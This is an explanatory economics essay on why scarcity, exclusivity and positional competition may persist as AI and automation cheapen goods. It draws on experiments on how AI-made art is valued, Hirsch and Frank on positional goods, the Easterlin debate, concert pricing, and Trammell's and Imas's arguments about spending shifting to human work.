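People also value AI work less for reasons that have little to do with exclusivity. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers showed the same paintings with different labels. People found a painting less beautiful and worth less when they thought a machine had made it. In one experiment, this was true even when they said they could not tell human and AI paintings apart. People may value the maker's effort or feel a connection to a human mind. Researchers at Columbia Business School found that people valued art labeled as AI-made 62% less than art labeled as human-made.

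However, people don't always pay less for work they say they value less. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story and told some of them that AI had written it. Those people found the story less authentic and evocative, but they gave up just as much of their study payment to read the ending as the others did. Yet 40% of participants had said they would pay less for AI writing, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025).

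The difference between stories and prints may be that owning the only copy of a print gives a person something others lack, while reading the end of a story does not. If so, automation threatens social value mainly in things people collect, wear or display, and much less in things they simply use. Consistent with this, *When AI-Generated Art Enters the Market, Consumers Win — and Artists Lose* (Waikar, 2025) reports that sales on one online image marketplace rose after AI images arrived, although human sellers did worse.

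### From $5 T-shirts to real markets

The stakes in the experiments were a few dollars that participants had just received from the experimenters, and nobody could buy the goods elsewhere. Exclusion was also the most noticeable thing about the purchase, whereas shoppers rarely learn who wanted a good and went without. Imas and Madarász put little weight on their estimate of α, about 0.9 in the T-shirt study, partly because people may exaggerate how much others want the shirt.

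Companies still act as if exclusion is profitable. Imas and Madarász note that some luxury brands destroy undamaged stock to avoid selling it cheaply, and that limited-edition versions of ordinary products such as trainers sell at markups of 800–1,000% over similar products. These prices also reflect fashion and the hope of resale, so they do not show how much buyers would pay just for the pleasure of excluding others.

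The fourth study suggests a limit on how far sellers will go to keep cheap goods scarce. If everyone can buy the print at $4, half of the 100 participants do. If the seller bars 40 people at random, half of the other 60 buy at $6. When a print costs $2 to make, the seller earns $120 with exclusion and $100 without it. When it costs nothing, those profits are $180 and $200. Using the full range of bids, Imas and Madarász find that exclusion raises profit as long as a print costs at least $2 to make. As automation brings the cost of a good close to zero, the seller gives up more profit by turning customers away.

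A seller must also be able to stop others from supplying the same thing. De Beers can close its own mines but cannot stop factories from growing diamonds. An artist who promises to make only one copy has more control, because nobody else can supply that artist's work. An artist's name can give even machine-made art some scarcity. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that *Augmented Intelligence*, Christie's 2025 auction of AI art, raised $728,784, including $277,200 for a single work by Refik Anadol.

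Certificates prove something about a good that buyers cannot see. Gem laboratories use instruments to tell mined diamonds from laboratory-grown ones, and the premium for mined stones depends on their reports. In 2025 the Gemological Institute of America, the best-known of these laboratories, announced that it would stop giving laboratory-grown stones the detailed colour and clarity grades it gives mined ones and would sort them into broad categories instead. Reports on the two kinds of stone will therefore differ more, even when the stones look alike.

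Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) are digital certificates that record who owns a particular item, often an image that anyone can copy for free. *Artificial Authenticity* (Adler, 2023) compares them with the art market, where buyers also pay vast sums for originals although identical copies cost almost nothing. Most NFTs have since lost nearly all their value. Each token was unique, but anyone could issue new ones, and few people still wanted the old ones.

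Labels for human-made work raise the same doubt about demand. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) distinguishes a premium for verified human work from a Veblen effect, in which a higher price makes buyers want the work more. According to the paper, nobody has systematically documented a Veblen effect for human-made goods. Cara, a portfolio site for artists that bans AI-generated work, is evidence that some people want human work kept separate, but not that buyers will keep paying extra for human work.

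## Homes and university places: competing for what cannot be multiplied

Factories can make diamonds, but automation cannot create more seafront or put more than a tenth of students in the top tenth. As automation makes other things cheaper, people have more money left to compete for what remains scarce. The British economist Fred Hirsch thought this competition would use up much of the benefit of growth.

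### Hirsch's two economies

In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, part of his book *Social Limits to Growth*, Hirsch (1976) argued that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's wish for distinction, exclusive access or a position of leadership. He divided the economy into material and positional parts. In the material economy, output per hour of work can keep rising without loss of quality, as it did in farming. The positional economy covers whatever is scarce in some absolute or social sense, or gets worse as more people use it.

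Hirsch never gave a short definition of a positional good. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) reconstructs one from Hirsch's examples, which include Old Master paintings, suburban land, leadership jobs and undiscovered holiday spots. On this reading, a positional good is a scarce good whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality, at least for some years.

Most economists now use "positional goods" as the American economist Robert Frank does, for goods that people value largely by comparison. Tyssedal suggests the name "fixed-supply goods" for Hirsch's kind. The top places in any ranking belong to both kinds, but someone may want a home by the sea without comparing it with what the neighbours have.

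Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want a good in fixed supply. If anyone can have it, it becomes crowded, as when families move to a suburb to be near the countryside and the next suburb then cuts them off from it. If ownership or zoning limits access, buyers in effect bid against each other, and the richest win. If the good is a job, employers raise their entry requirements, so candidates spend more years in education to get the same posts. The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of the book, takes its title from Hirsch's image of a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

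Critics accepted that such goods exist but thought Hirsch exaggerated their importance. Gershuny (1978), in *Standing on each other's shoulders?*, rejected the idea that growth merely pushes up the prices of scarce positional goods, and the history of food and light supports him. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, grants that not everyone can have a holiday home in the Hamptons, but argues that only the top jobs are positional.

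Richer people need not chase status more than poorer people do. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a discussion paper from Statistics Norway, points out that prices change as consumption grows, and that these price changes can outweigh people's declining interest in ordinary goods. For example, status can become more expensive, since outspending neighbours by 10% costs $3,000 if they spend $30,000 a year and $6,000 if they spend $60,000.

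### Nature, rank and rule

Whether growth can ever relieve a scarcity depends on its cause.

| Cause of scarcity | Example | What could relieve it |
|---|---|---|
| Nature | Land with a sea view | Taller buildings, faster transport, good substitutes |
| Rank | A place in the top tenth | Nothing, within that ranking |
| Rule | Capped admissions, zoning | A change of rule |

Many goods combine all three. Nature fixes the length of the shore, but planners decide whether ten bungalows or two hundred flats overlook it. If they allow the flats, 190 more households get the view, and the owners of the bungalows lose their quiet. A rule against the flats therefore protects some real quality, which is why Hirsch put crowding alongside scarcity. Owning the best house on the shore is a matter of rank, so only one household can do it, however many homes are built.

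### Two families and one school district

An invented example illustrates Frank's account of positional competition. The Greens and the Browns both want the only house for sale in a better school district. An identical house outside the district costs $300,000, and each family would pay up to $360,000 for the one inside it. Each can offer $300,000 or $320,000, and if the offers match, the seller tosses a coin. The table shows each family's average gain.

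| | Browns offer $300,000 | Browns offer $320,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Greens offer $300,000 | Greens $30,000, Browns $30,000 | Greens $0, Browns $40,000 |
| Greens offer $320,000 | Greens $40,000, Browns $0 | Greens $20,000, Browns $20,000 |

Whatever the Browns do, the Greens gain more by offering $320,000, and the same is true for the Browns, so both offer it. Each still has an even chance of getting the house, and each is $10,000 worse off on average than if both had held back. For the same reason, they then bid $330,000 and more, until the price reaches $360,000, which cancels the whole benefit of the school and leaves both families where they began.

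The $60,000 has gone to the seller, so it is a transfer, not a waste. If the buyers work longer hours to pay the mortgage, their extra work raises real GDP, but the seller gets to spend the money. Competition for jobs is more wasteful when an extra degree teaches nothing useful and only moves a candidate up the queue, because the years of study benefit nobody.

Frank believes that something like this happened to the American middle class. In a newspaper column that Econlib (2012) quotes, he draws on *The Two-Income Trap*, by Elizabeth Warren and Amelia Warren Tyagi, to argue that many second pay cheques go into "a largely fruitless bidding war" for homes near good schools. Econlib replies that government causes the war by tying schools to addresses. On this account, the scarcity comes from a rule. Without the rule, parents would not have to buy a house to get a school place, although the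 best schools would still need some way to choose among applicants, such as a lottery or an exam.

### Arms races and expenditure cascades

Comparison produces an arms race only when people compare some goods more closely than others. Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, explains that countries overspend on weapons because falling behind a rival in weapons is more dangerous than falling behind in living standards. Families likewise overspend on houses if they compare houses more closely than holidays. If they compared both equally, the drawback of a shorter holiday than the neighbours' would exactly offset the appeal of a bigger house, and they would have no reason to overspend.

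People can compete for relative position without envy, as Frank (2004) shows with the example of cars in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*. A driver's odds of dying in a collision rise about fivefold if the other vehicle is one of the largest sport utility vehicles, so as others buy heavier cars, a sensible parent buys a heavier one too.

Frank calls the spread of such spending an expenditure cascade. The rich build bigger houses, which changes what people slightly below them consider acceptable, and so on down the income scale. In the United States, the median new house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001. He thinks this is more than twice the growth that the rise in median earnings, about 15% since 1979, would explain. However, people who buy new houses tend to be richer than the median earner, so the comparison overstates the unexplained growth.

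Frank and two colleagues looked for cascades in the median house prices of 181 American school districts in 2000. They measured inequality as the income of a family at the 95th percentile divided by that of the median family. After allowing for median income, the share of retired people and spending per pupil, they found that each one-unit increase in this ratio was associated with a median house price $38,000 higher. The average median price across the sample was just under $125,000.

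Frank illustrates the result with two small cities. The median family in Danville, Indiana, earned about $10,000 less than the one in Mount Vernon, Illinois, yet the median house in Danville cost $130,900, compared with $62,280 in Mount Vernon. The inequality ratio was 4.6 in Danville and 2.0 in Mount Vernon. Frank's equation predicts a price gap of about $68,000, very close to the actual gap.

The pair also shows the weakness of the method. Danville is within commuting distance of Indianapolis, while Mount Vernon is far from any big city. High earners who work in a city buy homes in the towns around it, which raises both inequality and the price of land there, even if nobody compares houses. A conventional model with a fixed amount of land therefore predicts a link between inequality and house prices, although Frank says that conventional models predict none. In such a model, as in Hirsch's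 auction, buyers can bid up prices without any concern for status.

House prices were no higher in school districts that spent more per pupil, which does not fit well with the bidding-war story. Frank suggests that higher local taxes cancelled out the benefit of better-funded schools. He also notes that pupils do better when their classmates come from better-off families, so spending may be a poor measure of what parents are paying for.

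### How much of the spending is rivalry

American households spend about a third of their budgets on housing, up from roughly 30% in the mid-1980s. The rise is small compared with the fall in food's share over the last century, but it is in the direction Hirsch would have expected. Some of the extra spending paid for larger and better homes, which count as real output. The rest went to higher prices for similar homes, because of limits on building, competition for the best locations, or both.

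Economists can estimate how much building restrictions add to home prices by comparing the price of a little extra land with the price of a whole plot that comes with permission to build. Suppose a house on a quarter of an acre, about 11,000 square feet, sells for $600,000 and would cost $300,000 to rebuild. Buyers in the area pay $10 for each extra square foot of garden, so the plot is worth about $110,000 as land. The remaining $190,000 is the price of permission to have a house there, which looser rules could reduce. Competition over location mostly affects the $110,000, which also reflects the convenience of living near work.

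In much of the United States, houses sell for not much more than they cost to build. The gap between price and building cost is largest in coastal cities that allow little construction, so where housing is most expensive, limits on building are probably a bigger cause than competition for rank. Geography also contributes, because cities between sea and hills have less land to build on.

Selective universities look more like a case of rank. Harvard admits about 2,000 students a year, as it did in the mid-1990s, while applications have risen from about 18,000 to around 50,000. The rise in applications overstates the increase in competition, though. If ten students who each used to apply to a different one of ten universities now apply to all ten, every university receives ten times as many applications, but the number of places per student is unchanged.

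Harvard could admit more people, so its places are scarce partly because it limits them. But it could not multiply the advantage of getting in when most others did not. In the University of Ferrara's *Note Biografiche*, Fred Hirsch's son Donald argues that education is only partly positional. If a broadly educated workforce produces more, extra schooling benefits everyone. But employers also use degrees as a filter, even when a higher degree is a poor guide to whether a candidate suits the job.

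Donald Hirsch gives the example of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which put its course materials online for anyone to use and stressed that this was not the same as an MIT education. Teaching materials had become plentiful, but the number of places had hardly changed.

### Do people mind having less than others?

In the 1990s, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students and staff at Harvard's school of public health to choose between two worlds with the same prices. In the first, they would earn $50,000 while others earned $25,000. In the second, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. About half chose the first, where they would earn less but have more than everyone else. Respondents cared most about relative position when it came to attractiveness and praise from a supervisor, and least when it came to holiday time.

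Frank reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000. But they would rather have four weeks' holiday where others have six than two weeks where others have one.

These answers cost respondents nothing, unlike the bids for T-shirts and art prints in the exclusivity experiments. They also mix the desire for rank with the desire for things that rank can secure. Someone with no interest in rank itself might choose the lower income because the highest earner gets the house by the sea.

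Studies of actual behaviour and happiness avoid the first problem. Frank cites David Neumark and Andrew Postlewaite, who found that a woman whose sister's husband earned more than her own was 16–25% more likely than other women to look for paid work.

According to the World Database of Happiness' *Study Luttmer (2005)*, Erzo Luttmer studied how happiness varied with neighbours' earnings, using interviews between 1987 and 1994 with 8,944 Americans who lived in couples. He predicted average earnings in areas of about 100,000 people from the local mix of industries and occupations. People were less happy where others earned more, with a coefficient of −0.21 on the logarithm of neighbours' earnings.

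Ifcher, Zarghamee and Graham (2016), in *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives*, note that this loss was about as large as the gain from a person's own income. If both estimates are right, the two effects roughly cancel when everyone's income rises by the same percentage, so growth would leave people about as happy as before. Luttmer allowed for local house prices, so he read the result as a sign that people mind being poorer than their neighbours.

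In a large Gallup survey, Ifcher and colleagues found that people were happier when their ZIP code (about 7,500 people) was richer, but less happy when their metropolitan area (about 850,000 people) was richer. Richer neighbourhoods have better schools and parks and are safer, while richer cities cost more to live in. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, other people's income had either no effect on happiness or a positive one.

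That fits Hirsch's auction better than Frank's comparisons, since people in rich cities lose mainly by paying more for the same things. But Ifcher and colleagues found the reverse for poor people in poor ZIP codes, whose well-being was lower where their neighbours were richer and higher where their city was richer.

Another difficulty with surveys of this kind is that people choose where to live. The Dutch Postcode Lottery avoids this problem by drawing postal codes at random. Each week it draws one code, which covers 19 households on average, and gives cash and a new BMW to residents who bought tickets. Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues report in *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* that about a third of the households in a typical winning code receive a prize worth about eight months' income, while their neighbours' incomes do not change.

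In *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2010), Kuhn and colleagues found that people who had no ticket but lived next door to winners spent significantly more on cars than other people without tickets. In a 2008 version, they also found an effect on renovations to the outside of houses. Frank would predict this pattern, since both kinds of spending are visible from the street.

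Six months later, the neighbours were no less happy. But the winners were no happier either, so the survey may not have been sensitive enough to detect changes of this size. A single prize may also affect a neighbour's sense of rank less than years of higher pay would. The experiment is good evidence that visible spending spreads, but it doesn't show whether this makes people worse off.

### Easterlin against Stevenson and Wolfers

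If rivalry cancelled out most gains from growth, countries should get richer without getting happier. In 1974 Richard Easterlin reported something close to this, now called the Easterlin paradox. At any one time, richer people and countries are happier than poorer ones, but countries that grow faster over the long run do not become happier faster. In Japan, an early example, income per person rose many-fold after 1960 while average happiness in surveys hardly changed.

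Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers disagree. Their 2012 analysis with Daniel Sacks, summarised by Reason (2020), found that growth raises happiness over time and found no income beyond which more money stops mattering. When Easterlin responded with new figures, Wolfers wrote in Brookings' *Debunking the Easterlin Paradox, Again* that Easterlin had offered a mishmash of statistics without answering their tests.

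The two sides partly measure different things. O'Connor, who has worked with Easterlin, points out in *The Easterlin Paradox* (2026) that happiness falls in a recession and recovers afterwards. Income and happiness therefore rise together in short series, even if neither has any lasting effect on the other. O'Connor compares trends over at least ten years and separates out 13 formerly communist countries whose surveys began only after their economies had collapsed. In Nigeria, GDP per person more than quintupled between 1990 and 2012, while average life satisfaction fell.

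O'Connor cites data on up to 123 countries. On the largest estimate, a country that grew one percentage point a year faster would need about 100 years to raise average happiness by one point. That much extra growth would make the country only about 2.7 times as rich as it would otherwise be. *The Easterlin Paradox at 50* (Oparina, Clark and Layard, 2026) compares over 150 countries and finds that a country 2.7 times as rich as another scores about 0.6 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. O'Connor's largest estimate is therefore at least as large as the undisputed difference between rich and poor countries. The stronger evidence for the paradox is that the long-run relationship between growth and happiness is not statistically distinguishable from zero in either rich or poor countries.

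Oparina and colleagues, using data from 2009 to 2019, disagree about poor countries. They find that income raises happiness there, both between countries and over time. In rich countries, they find that income has no significant separate effect after adjusting for factors such as health and social support. But rich countries presumably have some of that health and support because they are rich, so the adjustment may remove part of growth's effect on happiness.

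Even if Easterlin is right, rivalry is only one explanation. O'Connor also lists pollution, weaker social ties and people getting used to higher incomes. But growth is more likely to go with rising happiness where income inequality is stable or falling, which suggests that comparison with others plays a part.

### Rivalry when machines make the rest

Automation could make competing cheaper. In his Forethought essay, Trammell uses the term "contest goods" for things whose value depends on how much one side has compared with the other. His examples include lawsuits, marketing, weapons, hacking and cybersecurity, religious or political evangelism, and beauty products.

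An invented lawsuit shows why spending on such goods may not fall as they become plentiful. Two sisters dispute an inheritance of $100,000, and each one's chance of winning equals her share of all the legal work that the two of them buy. If both buy h hours, an extra hour raises a sister's chance by about 1/(4h). She stops buying when that gain, multiplied by $100,000, equals the price of an hour:

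hours each sister buys = $100,000 ÷ (4 × price per hour)

At $250 an hour, each sister buys 100 hours of legal work for $25,000. If software cuts the price to $25 an hour, each buys 1,000 hours for the same total, and their chances are still even. The quantity of legal work has risen tenfold, but its share of spending has not changed and neither sister has gained anything.

The extra hours would count as growth in real GDP. If such contests took a steady 5% of all spending, a tenfold rise in their quantity would add about 12% to measured output. This is the opposite of the error with Facebook, where people benefit but almost none of the benefit appears in GDP.

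Trammell treats a steady share as the natural middle case between his examples of law, where the share eventually falls, and war, where it can keep rising. Some contest spending is also useful in itself. An advertisement may both tell people about a product they want and take customers from a rival.

Trammell expects that the rich will at first bid up the prices of scarce things, as many do now. But they might also compete through wealth itself, since a person can gain status by owning something productive that others admire. People accept lower returns to own sports teams, racehorses or newspapers, and Trammell suspects that similar motives played a part when Elon Musk bought Twitter and Jeff Bezos founded the rocket company Blue Origin. In the purest case, people compete for places on a list of the wealthiest.

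Over time, those who compete by investing come to own most of the wealth. Suppose two people start with equal fortunes that earn 10% a year. One spends half of the return on monuments and parties, and the other reinvests everything. After 50 years, the investor owns about 91% of their combined wealth. This kind of rivalry would not hold back output, since it pays for more machines. In Trammell's extreme case, two such people could direct nearly all of an economy's income into capital, whether or not anyone else benefited.

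This assumes that there is a single contest and that people care about their place in it. Most people compare themselves with a much smaller group. Frank, who argued that competition for position leads to arms races, quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy beggars who earn more, not millionaires. Someone with an unremarkable income may also be the best cook in the family and a respected member of a choir.

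If people can choose which rankings matter to them, more of them can have high status. With one ranking, 10% of people are in the top tenth. With five unrelated rankings, about 41% are in the top tenth of at least one, and with ten, about 65%. A richer society with more free time could support more clubs, sports and crafts, which would give people more ways to be good at something.

The calculation is optimistic because rankings are often related. Money buys coaching, equipment and time to practise, so the same people may do well in several rankings. Doing well in a ranking also helps only those who care about it, and a teenager with the wrong clothes cannot easily decide that school does not matter. Frank describes a 13-year-old girl in Illinois, from a poor family in a wealthy town, whose classmates laughed at her when she asked where they had bought a shirt.

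Adding rankings also does not increase the supply of goods that are scarce by nature or by rule. A chess champion and a marathon winner may each be content with their standing, but if both want the same house above the beach, one will have to outbid the other.

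## Live performers: whether spending moves to human work

If people use the money they save on machine-made goods to buy other people's work, rather than to bid up the price of houses above the beach, displaced workers can find new jobs and output can rise. Trammell calls a good human-intrinsic if human involvement is part of what the buyer wants, as it is at a concert. Music is a useful test of whether spending moves to such goods, because anyone can now copy a recording for almost nothing, but a concert still needs musicians to perform.

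### Recorded music after free copying

Napster, the first popular file-sharing service, appeared in 1999 and let people copy songs without paying. Fortune (2017) reports that Americans spent $7.7 billion on recorded music in 2016, about half as much as in 1999, even after spending rose 11% in a year. Adjusted for inflation, spending was about a third of its 1999 level.

The sceptical argument fits those years well, but spending then recovered. Record companies' worldwide revenue rose from $14 billion in 2014 to $29.6 billion in 2024, according to *IFPI looks at a decade of digital transformation in the music industry* (Rechardt, 2025). The *Global Music Report 2026* (2026) from IFPI, the industry's international trade body, gives a figure of $31.7 billion for 2025, with 837 million people using paid streaming accounts.

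Listeners now pay for access to a catalogue instead of for each album. RIAA's *Year-End Recorded Revenue Report* (2026) reports 106.5 million paid accounts in the United States, which brought record companies $6.4 billion in 2025, or about $60 per account. An extra song costs the subscriber nothing, but the companies can still charge for the bundle because copyright stops anyone else from selling it more cheaply. Patents protect the price of the wonder drugs in Turner's example in the same way.

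American recorded music revenue was $11.5 billion in 2025, but the RIAA now counts at wholesale prices, so the figure is not comparable with Fortune's retail figures. The total includes $1 billion from vinyl records, whose sales have grown for 19 years although the same music is on every streaming service.

### Whether concerts gained from free recordings

Concert prices rose sharply at about the time copying spread. The economist Alan Krueger studied them using box-office records from the trade publication Pollstar. His paper *The Economics of Real Superstars* (2005) reports that the average ticket price rose 82% between 1996 and 2003, while consumer prices rose 17%. Krueger's longer series, published by PBS, shows that ticket prices rose nearly 400% from 1981 to 2012, while consumer prices rose 150%. Together, the two series imply that ticket prices rose faster than inflation, by more than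 six percentage points a year between 1996 and 2003 and by about one point a year in the rest of the period.

In slides from a later talk, Krueger (2018) called one explanation the "Bowie Theory". David Bowie had predicted in 2002 that music would become like running water or electricity, and that musicians should prepare to tour a lot. The reasoning is that bands used to keep concert tickets cheap because each extra fan in the hall might buy an album, and they lost that reason once fans could copy albums.

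Suppose a band would fill 10,000 seats if tickets were free, and loses 100 buyers for every dollar it charges. An extra fan costs the band nothing. If each fan at the show also buys an album that earns the band $20, the most profitable ticket price is $40. If fans copy the album instead of buying it, the most profitable price is $50.

| | Ticket price | Tickets sold | Ticket income | Album profit | Band's total |
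|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans buy the album | $40 | 6,000 | $240,000 | $120,000 | $360,000 |
| Fans copy the album | $50 | 5,000 | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |

The ticket price rises by 25%, but fans spend only 4% more on tickets, fewer of them see the show, and the band is poorer. Rising ticket prices are therefore weak evidence that spending has moved to live music.

The Wilson Quarterly's *The End of Music?* reports that pop stars' ticket sales fell from some 30 million in 2000 to 22 million in 2003, when a quarter of seats went unsold. Differences between kinds of music also support the theory. According to Princeton University's *Economist Alan Krueger examines pricing of concert tickets* (2002), ticket prices rose 74% for rock and pop, where copying was common, and 23.4% for jazz and blues. American wages rose by about 20% in the same five years or so, so jazz and blues prices rose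 roughly as much as the Baumol effect alone would predict.

Krueger called the conclusion tentative and listed other possible causes, including the growing pull of superstars and the concentration of concert promotion in fewer firms. Bands had also long charged too little for the best seats, partly because a sold-out show is more fun for everyone and partly because they did not want to seem greedy to fans. Ticket touts resold those seats for more. If bands then raised their prices and took the touts' profit, the official price rose even though some fans paid no more than before.

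The recent boom in touring is different because attendance rose along with prices. Pollstar's *2025 Year End Business Analysis* (2025) shows that the world's top 100 tours took in $8.9 billion in 2025, 61% more than in 2019. The average ticket price rose 38%, from $96.17 to $132.62, and the tours sold about 17% more tickets. American consumer prices rose by about a quarter over the same years, so extra tickets account for nearly two-thirds of the growth after inflation.

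Free copying cannot be the reason this time, since spending on recordings was growing too. Streaming may have helped by introducing listeners to more bands. *Streaming Stimulates the Live Concert Industry*, which uses evidence from YouTube, supports this explanation. But demand has limits. Revenue from the top 100 tours fell 6% in 2025. Pollstar (2026) reports that by the middle of 2026, the average concert in North America earned 7.8% less than a year before, while the number of shows had risen 8.6%, so total revenue barely changed.

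Most of the money goes to a small number of performers. Amplifiers and screens let one singer entertain a stadium, and the average stadium show in 2025 sold 56,272 tickets and took in $7.11 million. Shows at venues with 750 seats or fewer took in an average of $10,627, down 18.6% over three years. *Rockonomics* (Connolly and Krueger, 2005) describes concerts as performers' main source of income, but a shift in spending to live music can make stars richer without giving many other people work.

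### Thompson's reply to Trammell and Patel

The labour share is the fraction of national income paid to workers rather than to owners of capital and land. It has been around 60% in rich countries for a long time. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argued that advanced AI and robots will eventually push it towards zero. In their account, accumulating machines has raised wages until now because machines needed people to use them, just as a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. Once robots can use the hammers, adding machines will no longer require more workers. Because a few people own most of the capital, Trammell and Patel expect income to become extremely unequal unless governments tax capital heavily.

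The technology writer Ben Thompson disagreed in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He doubts that anyone would suffer if robots could supply every material want, or that present property rights would survive in such a world. He also claims that people will still want other people, which bears on music. He expects robots to be able to provide sex and podcasts, but most people to prefer humans for both. Dating and the competition for partners would then support an economy of their own, because a perfect object that every household can have wouldn't impress a partner.

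Thompson also finds an inconsistency in the worry about inequality. If everyone has plenty, inequality hurts mainly because people compare themselves with others. Anyone who expects people to keep envying each other should also expect them to keep wanting human company and human work.

This is a fair point about motives, but it leaves open how much people will pay, and to whom. Thompson's evidence is thin. In early 2026, Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-generated video, ranked 59th in Apple's App Store, behind at least ten social apps whose content comes mostly from people. Podcasting has the same limitation as stadium concerts, since one popular host can serve millions of listeners.

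### Imas and the relational sector

Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago who also works for Google DeepMind, extends the idea beyond performers to a broader "relational sector". This sector supplies goods and services whose value depends partly on the human who provides them. It also includes teachers, nurses, therapists, childcare workers, fitness instructors, clergy and hotel staff. Imas expects spending and jobs in rich countries to move to this sector as AI makes other things cheap.

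Imas opens with the example of Starbucks. Machines can easily make coffee, and the company had automated more of the work and run its shops with fewer people. It then decided this was a mistake, hired more baristas per shop and rolled back some of the automation. Its chief executive, Brian Niccol, said that handwritten notes on cups, ceramic cups and better seats had encouraged customers to stay. But only the notes depend on a human touch, and customers may have returned because shops with more staff served them faster.

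Household budgets are better evidence. In the US government's 2022 survey of consumer spending, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth. The gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. If the richest fifth spent, say, seven times as much as the poorest on restaurant meals, the share of their budget going to those meals would be about 60% larger.

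Restaurant bills also pay for rent and ingredients, so these categories are only a rough guide to spending on human work. Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* calculates how much of each good's price goes to workers, including those in its supply chain. It finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. Growth should therefore raise the demand for workers, if people who become richer start to spend as the rich do now.

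That is a version of the income effect, which Comin and colleagues found to be the main reason workers left farming. Imas adds that the effect could stay strong in the relational sector because wants that depend on comparison with others are hard to satisfy. The experiments with T-shirts and art prints suggested that people want some things more when others cannot have them.

### How a mild taste for human work can take over the budget

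In the Forethought essay, Trammell shows that even a weak preference for human work could be enough. Let K be the quantity of machine-made goods per person and L the quantity of human work that each person buys. Everyone's benefit is:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

Machine-made goods can give people at most 10 units of benefit, and human work at most 1, however much of either they have. People could live well without any human work.

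Suppose K grows while L stays at 1, because human time is limited. Prices follow marginal value, which is 10e^−K for machine-made goods and e^−1, or about 0.37, for human work. Human work's share of spending is then 0.37 ÷ (0.37 + 10Ke^−K).

| Machine-made goods (K) | Benefit from machine-made goods | Benefit from human work | Human work's share of spending | Real GDP (K = 1 is 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
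| 1 | 6.3 | 0.6 | 9% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 9.9 | 0.6 | 52% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 99% | 4.2 |

At K = 10, people spend almost all their money on each other's work, although machines still supply 94% of the benefit. Like water in Adam Smith's example, machine-made goods cost very little in total because the last unit is worth almost nothing.

Automation would not have shrunk this economy, since real GDP rises throughout the table, though more and more slowly. Between K = 5 and K = 10, machine-made goods double but real GDP grows by only 13%, because by then most spending goes on something whose quantity does not change.

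With the same preferences, human work is a luxury. If there are five units of machine-made goods and one of human work per person, someone with less than 38% of the average budget buys no human work. Above that level, the share of spending that goes to human work rises with the budget towards about five-sixths. Hubmer and Imas see this pattern in household data.

Trammell thinks standard models of growth leave out this possibility because they treat output as a single thing that people can consume or turn into machines. In such models, workers keep a large share of income only if machines cannot be built without them. In Trammell's example, robots build all the robots, but people still pay for human performers.

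Trammell nevertheless doubts that this will happen.

### Other scarce things, and scarce time

Natural beaches, minerals, historical objects, clear flight paths for private jets and anything under patent would remain scarce, as human work would. If their quantities also stay fixed, they compete with human work for the money people save on automated goods. Mining is 1.2% of American GDP. Arts, entertainment and recreation are 1.1%, and wages in that sector are less than 0.6%. Spending on contest goods such as lawsuits and weapons could also hold steady or rise.

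Some people may also never have enough of what machines can make. For example, they may always want to live longer or, like some utilitarians, to fund the creation of more happy artificial minds. If these people save the most, they could come to own most of the wealth, as could people who compete by investing.

Time is a more ordinary obstacle. Going to a concert uses up an evening, so its real cost includes whatever else people could have done. Trammell changes the formula to allow for this:

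u = (1 − L) × N(1 − e^−K) + L

L is the fraction of time that people spend on a human-intrinsic good, and N is the quality of the machine-made alternatives. If N is 2, an hour with machine-made entertainment is better than an hour with a human performer once K exceeds about 0.7. Above that value, nobody attends a concert, even if it is free. People already spend far more in total on films than on live theatre, although a theatre ticket often costs more.

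The all-or-nothing result comes from assuming that each additional hour with a human is worth as much as the last, and likewise for machines. If people tire of any single kind of entertainment, they will keep some time for the others. The evidence from teenage leisure is mixed. The Wilson Quarterly reports that the share of American teenagers who had been to a rock concert in the previous year fell from 40% in 1976 to 31% in 2000, while the share who had been to a professional sports event rose from 43% to 63%. Many had come to prefer sports to concerts, but sports events are also live performances by humans.

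### The Mongolian economist

Trammell's main objection is that new products can draw spending away from human work. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have noticed that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts, while a song would always take as long to sing. The economist could have used the formula above, with songs in place of human work, to predict that singers would one day earn nearly all income. A thousand years later, Mongolians spend almost nothing on singers. They buy products such as cars and smartphones instead, which no number of horses could replace.

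Trammell writes the benefit from machine-made goods as N(1 − e^(−K/N)), where K is the quantity of those goods and N is the ceiling on what they can do for people. Inventions raise N. When K and N are both 10, human work gets 9% of spending, as in the first row of the table. The quantity of machine-made goods then rises fivefold, to 50.

| Ceiling on benefit from machine-made goods | Human work's share of spending |
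|---|---|
| Stays at 10 | 52% |
| Doubles to 20 | 8% |
| Rises fivefold to 50 | 2% |

If new products double the ceiling, human work gains no share, even if quantities grow by more than that.

Coca-Cola is Trammell's modern example. The original drink made up over 50% of American soda sales in 1940 and makes up under 20% today. The company controls its supply, and nobody else may sell the same drink. Rivals invented many different drinks and did not make enough of any one to satiate buyers. If they had only made more and more of one other soda, that soda would have become nearly worthless and Coca-Cola's share would have grown.

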